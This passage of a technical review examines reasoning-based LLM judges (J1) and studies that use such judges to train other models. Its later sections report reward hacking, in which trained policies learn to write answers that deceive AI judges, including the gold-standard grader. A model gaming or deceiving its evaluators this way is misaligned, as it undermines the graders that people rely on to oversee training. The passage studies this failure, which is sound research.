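### What the reasoning adds

J1's reasoning takes computing time, so it matters whether a model could judge as well without writing any. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a scalar reward model from the same Llama 3.1 8B on the same pairs. It averaged 66.6, against 69.2 for J1.

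The score of 69.2 is much higher than the 61.8 in the main results, though both are for the 8B pairwise judge. The difference comes from JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, where this comparison appears to use single-order accuracy. The published table also seems to have two column headings swapped. It lists 73.4 as J1's JudgeBench score, but everywhere else that is its RM-Bench score. The results below have the headings switched back.

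| Benchmark | Scalar model | J1 8B, in this comparison | J1 8B, in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 57.5 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 74.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 51.1 | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 67.8 | 68.8 | 48.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 69.2 | 61.8 |

Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1's biggest advantage is on RM-Bench. If the headings are swapped, its biggest advantage is on JudgeBench, and the scalar model is slightly ahead of J1 on RM-Bench.

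The choice of measure matters even more. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so swapping the answers can't change its verdict, and its accuracy is the same under the strict measure. It would beat the pairwise judge by 51.1 to 42.0 on JudgeBench and by 66.6 to 61.8 on average. Whitehouse and colleagues don't publish that comparison, so this is an inference that depends on reading their table correctly. Someone who needs only one verdict per pair can reasonably use the single-order scores, where J1 wins. But the result is much less favorable to reasoning for anyone who needs verdicts that don't depend on answer order.

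The pointwise J1 judge does better against the scalar model. As with the scalar model, swapping the order of the answers can't change its verdict, and it scored 57.7 on JudgeBench, compared with the scalar model's 51.1. On PPE it scored 54.5 with one judgment per answer, below the scalar model's 57.5, but reached 60.4 when it averaged 32 scores. At this size, written reasoning seems to help, although on PPE the judge needed many samples to come out ahead.

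Saha and colleagues had run a related test for EvalPlanner, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. A version trained to give only verdicts scored 86.2 on RewardBench. Imitating examples of correct reasoning raised the score to 86.8, and adding DPO, which taught the model which reasoning worked, raised it to 90.5. The test doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method, because they don't report results for a verdict-only model trained with DPO.

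For judges without special training, the value of reasoning depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models judging with and without a written explanation. Most were less consistent without one, but on hard comparisons some of the strongest models did as well or better.

More training data can also make up for a lack of reasoning. *Skill-RM* reports a JudgeBench score of 80.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on millions of preference pairs. The 32B J1 judge, which is four times as large and reasons before every verdict, scores 71.4.

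## Using a J1 judge to train another model

The J1 paper tested its judges on fixed benchmarks and didn't use them to train another model. In 2026, several teams tried training other models with reasoning judges. In this setup, the judge scores answers from a second model, called the policy, which learns to write answers that score higher.

Training another model with a J1 judge is a harder test of the judge than a benchmark. The model being trained, called the policy, keeps shifting toward whatever answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, while the answers in a benchmark stay fixed. A judge that gives slightly too much credit for confident writing might lose a point or two on a benchmark, but a policy can learn to sound confident every time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns more reward without doing the task better.

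### The RLLM training loop

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, who include five of J1's seven authors, ran the most direct test in *RLLM* (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). They trained a J1 judge and then used it to train a much smaller model in mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a longer paper by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), includes the same experiments.

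The policy was Qwen3 1.7B. Before any training, it wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Balancing the two labels gave 18,774 examples. A 32B Qwen3 model then learned to judge these answers one at a time. It wrote a thinking trace and a score of 0 or 1, and received a reward when the score matched the label.

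Here another model assigns the labels, so the judge can learn that model's mistakes. The labels for J1's original pairs came from how the researchers built the pairs.

In the second stage, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 problems. The judge scored every answer, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The policy received only the scores, not the judge's reasoning.

### Gains in mathematics

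The team tested the policy on five competition exams and a set of physics problems. The judges and reward models in this table did not see the correct answers during training.

| Source of the reward | Size | Exam average | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM, scalar | 8B | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 8B | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-RM, scalar | 7B | 36.1 | 16.2 |
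| Llama 3.1, prompted to judge | 8B | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, prompted to judge | 1.7B | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3, prompted to judge | 32B | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted to judge | 120B | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| J1 judge | 32B | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The policy trained with the J1 judge averaged 43.4, compared with 36.0 for the one trained with Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading scalar reward model. The exams have known answers, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from its judge would not have improved on them. OpenAI's o3 graded the physics answers. Aggarwal and colleagues found that o3 was right in 94% of 168 cases where it disagreed with a rule-based checker.

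It's less clear that the written reasoning caused the gain over scalar models, because the J1 judge is four times their size. When the team prompted Llama 3.1 8B, the base of Skywork's scalar model, to reason and then score, the policy trained with it did no better than the one trained with Skywork's model. But the 1.7B Qwen3 judge beat all three scalar models, so size doesn't fully explain the gain either.

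Training the judge with J1 raised the average score by only 1.5 points over prompting the same 32B model to judge, and even that gain is uncertain. Nearly all of it comes from one exam, HMMT 2024, where the scores were 33.3 and 26.7. Those are exactly 10 and 8 problems out of 30, which suggests single runs rather than the average of 16 runs that the paper describes. Without that exam, the averages are 45.9 with the J1 judge and 45.7 with the prompted one, while the J1 judge's lead over Skywork hardly changes.

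The team also trained a version of the judge that sees the correct answer. The policy averaged 43.2 when trained with this judge and 35.7 when trained with Math-Verify, a program that checks final answers by rule. This comparison favors the judge because the team chose training problems whose answers Math-Verify couldn't reliably check. When trained on problems Math-Verify could check, the policy reached 40.9 with the judge and 39.6 with Math-Verify.

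The more useful comparison is between training with the rule on easy-to-check problems, which scored 39.6, and training with the J1 judge on hard-to-check problems without answers, which scored 43.4. If this result holds up, developers can train on many problems they previously had to leave out.

### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge must train on answers from the policy it will later score, which they call on-policy training. They used the same recipe to train two more 32B judges on answers from other models. Each of the three judges became more accurate on answers like those in its own training data.

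| Source of the judge's training answers | Policy's exam average | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, the policy | 43.4 | 45.9 |

A judge trained on another model's answers was a slightly worse source of reward than an untrained one. This remains true if HMMT 2024 is excluded, though the differences are small and each row seems to be one training run. The original J1 judges were trained on Mixtral's answers, so this evidence suggests that using one to train a newer model might gain little over prompting an untrained judge well.

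Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary page for the project, states the aim of training the judge "as on-policy as possible". The RLLM judge falls short of that aim because it learned from the policy's answers before the policy's training began, then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 steps while the policy changed.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept updating the judge instead. One model invents tasks, a second answers them, and a judge scores the answers. After each round, the judge trains on new pairs of answers with a winner fixed in advance, much as in J1. In some pairs, an answer from the model trained to answer tasks should beat one from the model that invents them. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt.

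The 4B answering model averaged 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and 20.8 on open-ended ones with an updated judge, compared with 52.7 and 16.4 with a fixed judge. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, then the fixed-judge version stopped improving.

The researchers checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, which preferred the answering model's response to the task inventor's in 88% of pairs at the start and in more than 60% in every round. The assembled answers were also labeled as better, but Claude preferred them in only 21% of pairs in the first round, and in more than half only from the fourth round on. J-Zero's judge is a scalar model that writes no reasoning, and Chu and colleagues leave a reasoning judge for future work. Their result therefore supports keeping a judge up to date but doesn't test J1.

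### How strong the judge has to be

The second condition in *RLLM* is that the judge should be stronger than the policy. J1 training on the 1.7B model's own answers raised its accuracy as a judge from 56.6% to 56.9%, not far above guessing. The same training raised the 32B model's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1% on the same kind of answers. The policy trained with the J1-trained 1.7B judge scored 37.8, slightly worse than the 38.8 reached using the 1.7B judge without J1 training.

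"Must be stronger" is slightly overstated, because the untrained 1.7B judge still raised a policy of the same size from 35.2 to 38.8. The attempt to improve a weak judge by training it failed.

More accurate judging also improved the policy only slightly. An 11-point increase in judging accuracy at 32B came with the 1.5-point gain on exams. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest this is partly because the policy's answers vary too little. If its eight answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, even a perfect judge gives it nothing to learn from.

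### Open-ended requests, and the price of comparing answers

For open-ended requests the team switched to pairwise judging, which takes many more judgments during training. Eight answers need eight pointwise judgments, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Each answer's reward is the average of the scores it received. Another method picks one answer at random as the pivot and compares the other seven only with that one, which takes 14 judgments.

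One RLLM training step covers 256 answers to 32 prompts. With thinking traces as long as J1's, all-pairs judging would generate about 900,000 tokens per step, roughly ten times as many as pointwise judging.

The table shows how often AI graders preferred the trained policy to a fixed competitor. GPT-4o graded AlpacaEval, and GPT-4.1 graded the two parts of Arena-Hard. The judgment counts are based on the paper's description of the method.

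| Scoring method | Judgments per eight answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Groups of three | 56 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

All-pairs judging beat Skywork-Reward-V2, which reached 47.2, 6.0 and 8.4. In creative writing, the scalar model Athene-RM reached 15.8 and all-pairs judging reached 14.7, a difference within the margin of error. The extra comparisons seem to help most on hard prompts.

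None of this training used a J1 judge. According to the detailed results, the judge was Qwen3 1.7B with a prompt and no judge training, although the caption of the paper's overview chart gives the impression that it was a J1 model. The team left J1 training for open-ended tasks to future work.

These gains are also measured only by the judgments of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The exam gains can be checked against an answer key, but here the policy may have learned to produce responses that AI judges prefer, which may not be the ones people prefer.

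### Judges that agreed with the grader and still failed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reward hacking directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores, then used these judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Finally, they had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies on 1,000 new requests. Reward hacking shows up when the small judge's scores keep rising while the gold-standard scores fall.

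Some small judges learned to output only a score, while others learned to reason, either by reinforcement learning alone or by first imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Agreement in this table ranges from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Small judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Its rating of the final policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
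| 4B, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained with them turned out very differently. The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking. Someone choosing among these judges by benchmark score could not have predicted either result.

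The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone are the closest to J1, so this is the least favorable result for J1 in any of these studies. But unlike J1, they learned to match scores instead of picking winners from pairs, and they trained on answers from a pool of other models. Several were also no larger than the policies they scored, so those met neither condition in *RLLM*. An on-policy 32B judge might have worked better.

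The policies with high ratings also failed, because they had learned to write answers that deceive AI judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Policies could therefore exploit the gold-standard judge too. Because GPT-4.1 also graded the Arena-Hard results in *RLLM*, those results are harder to trust. RLLM's win rates there are low, so they don't look like the result of the same deception, but win rates alone can't rule out a milder version.

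Liu and colleagues also varied how long the 8B judge reasoned. Its agreement was 79.9 with traces of about 43 tokens, 86.0 with 200 tokens, and 89.3 with 982 tokens. The shortest traces led to the worst reward hacking, and only the longest produced policies that GPT-OSS-120B rated very highly. Those top-rated policies were the deceptive ones, so the result doesn't clearly favor longer reasoning. J1's pointwise traces are 300 to 400 tokens long, between the second and third settings.

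The J1 team used 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that training with a moderately accurate checker can make a policy worse. Their small checker, which compares final answers with the correct ones, agreed with human labels in 83% of disputed cases. Using it as the source of reward on problems with complicated answers lowered a 4B policy's average from 13.3 to 9.5, whereas using GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.8. The two checkers did almost equally well on problems with simple answers.

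### Reasoning against answer-only judges

None of the RLLM experiments included a judge of the same size trained to answer without reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made that comparison for creative writing. They trained a 32B evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to decide the winner of each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its labels to train two versions of Qwen3 judges from 0.6B to 14B. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, and the answer-only judges learned by imitation to output just "A" or "B".

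The researchers then used each judge to train a policy through online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories per prompt and learns from the judge's choice between them. The 32B evaluator compared stories from different points in training. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test pairs at every size, but the answer-only judges did better as sources of reward in seven of eight settings.

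| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight leads are clearly above zero. The intervals include only the variation that comes from the choice of comparisons, and repeating the training could change the results further.

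The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the harm. The 32B evaluator is also an answer-only model from the same family, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from two settings, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to half. A high rating also didn't guarantee variety, since 94% of the top answer-only policy's stories in one setting began with the same line.

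This seems to conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that reasoning judges did best, but their best judges had first imitated a stronger model's reasoning. Neither study found that judges trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, as J1's are, had a clear advantage over judges that give only an answer. Both studies used tasks without an answer key. Written reasoning may well help more in mathematics, where a judge can solve the problem while it reasons.

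Training the judge for longer could produce a worse policy. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. In another run, the reasoning judge's rating of its policy kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while the evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge scored slightly higher, at 542.

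Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which fits the advice in *RLLM*. For a 4B policy, the best judge was the 14B answer-only model. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8B model slightly beat the 14B model. The highest-rated policy had 8B parameters and was trained with a 4B judge, so a judge smaller than its policy can still be useful.

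The order in which a judge writes its reasoning and verdict may matter too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted two models to check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, and used the verdicts to train small policies. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results. With a 3B judge, writing the critique after the verdict gave the best policy, or tied for it, in all eight comparisons. When the critique comes first, a weak judge's mistakes in it may carry over into the verdict. With the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as judge, the same order ranked first in only four of eight comparisons, so the problem may shrink as judges improve.

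Zhang and colleagues also compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings were less accurate but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties. The mathematics judge in *RLLM* gives only 0 or 1, so it can't rank two correct answers even when one has much better reasoning.
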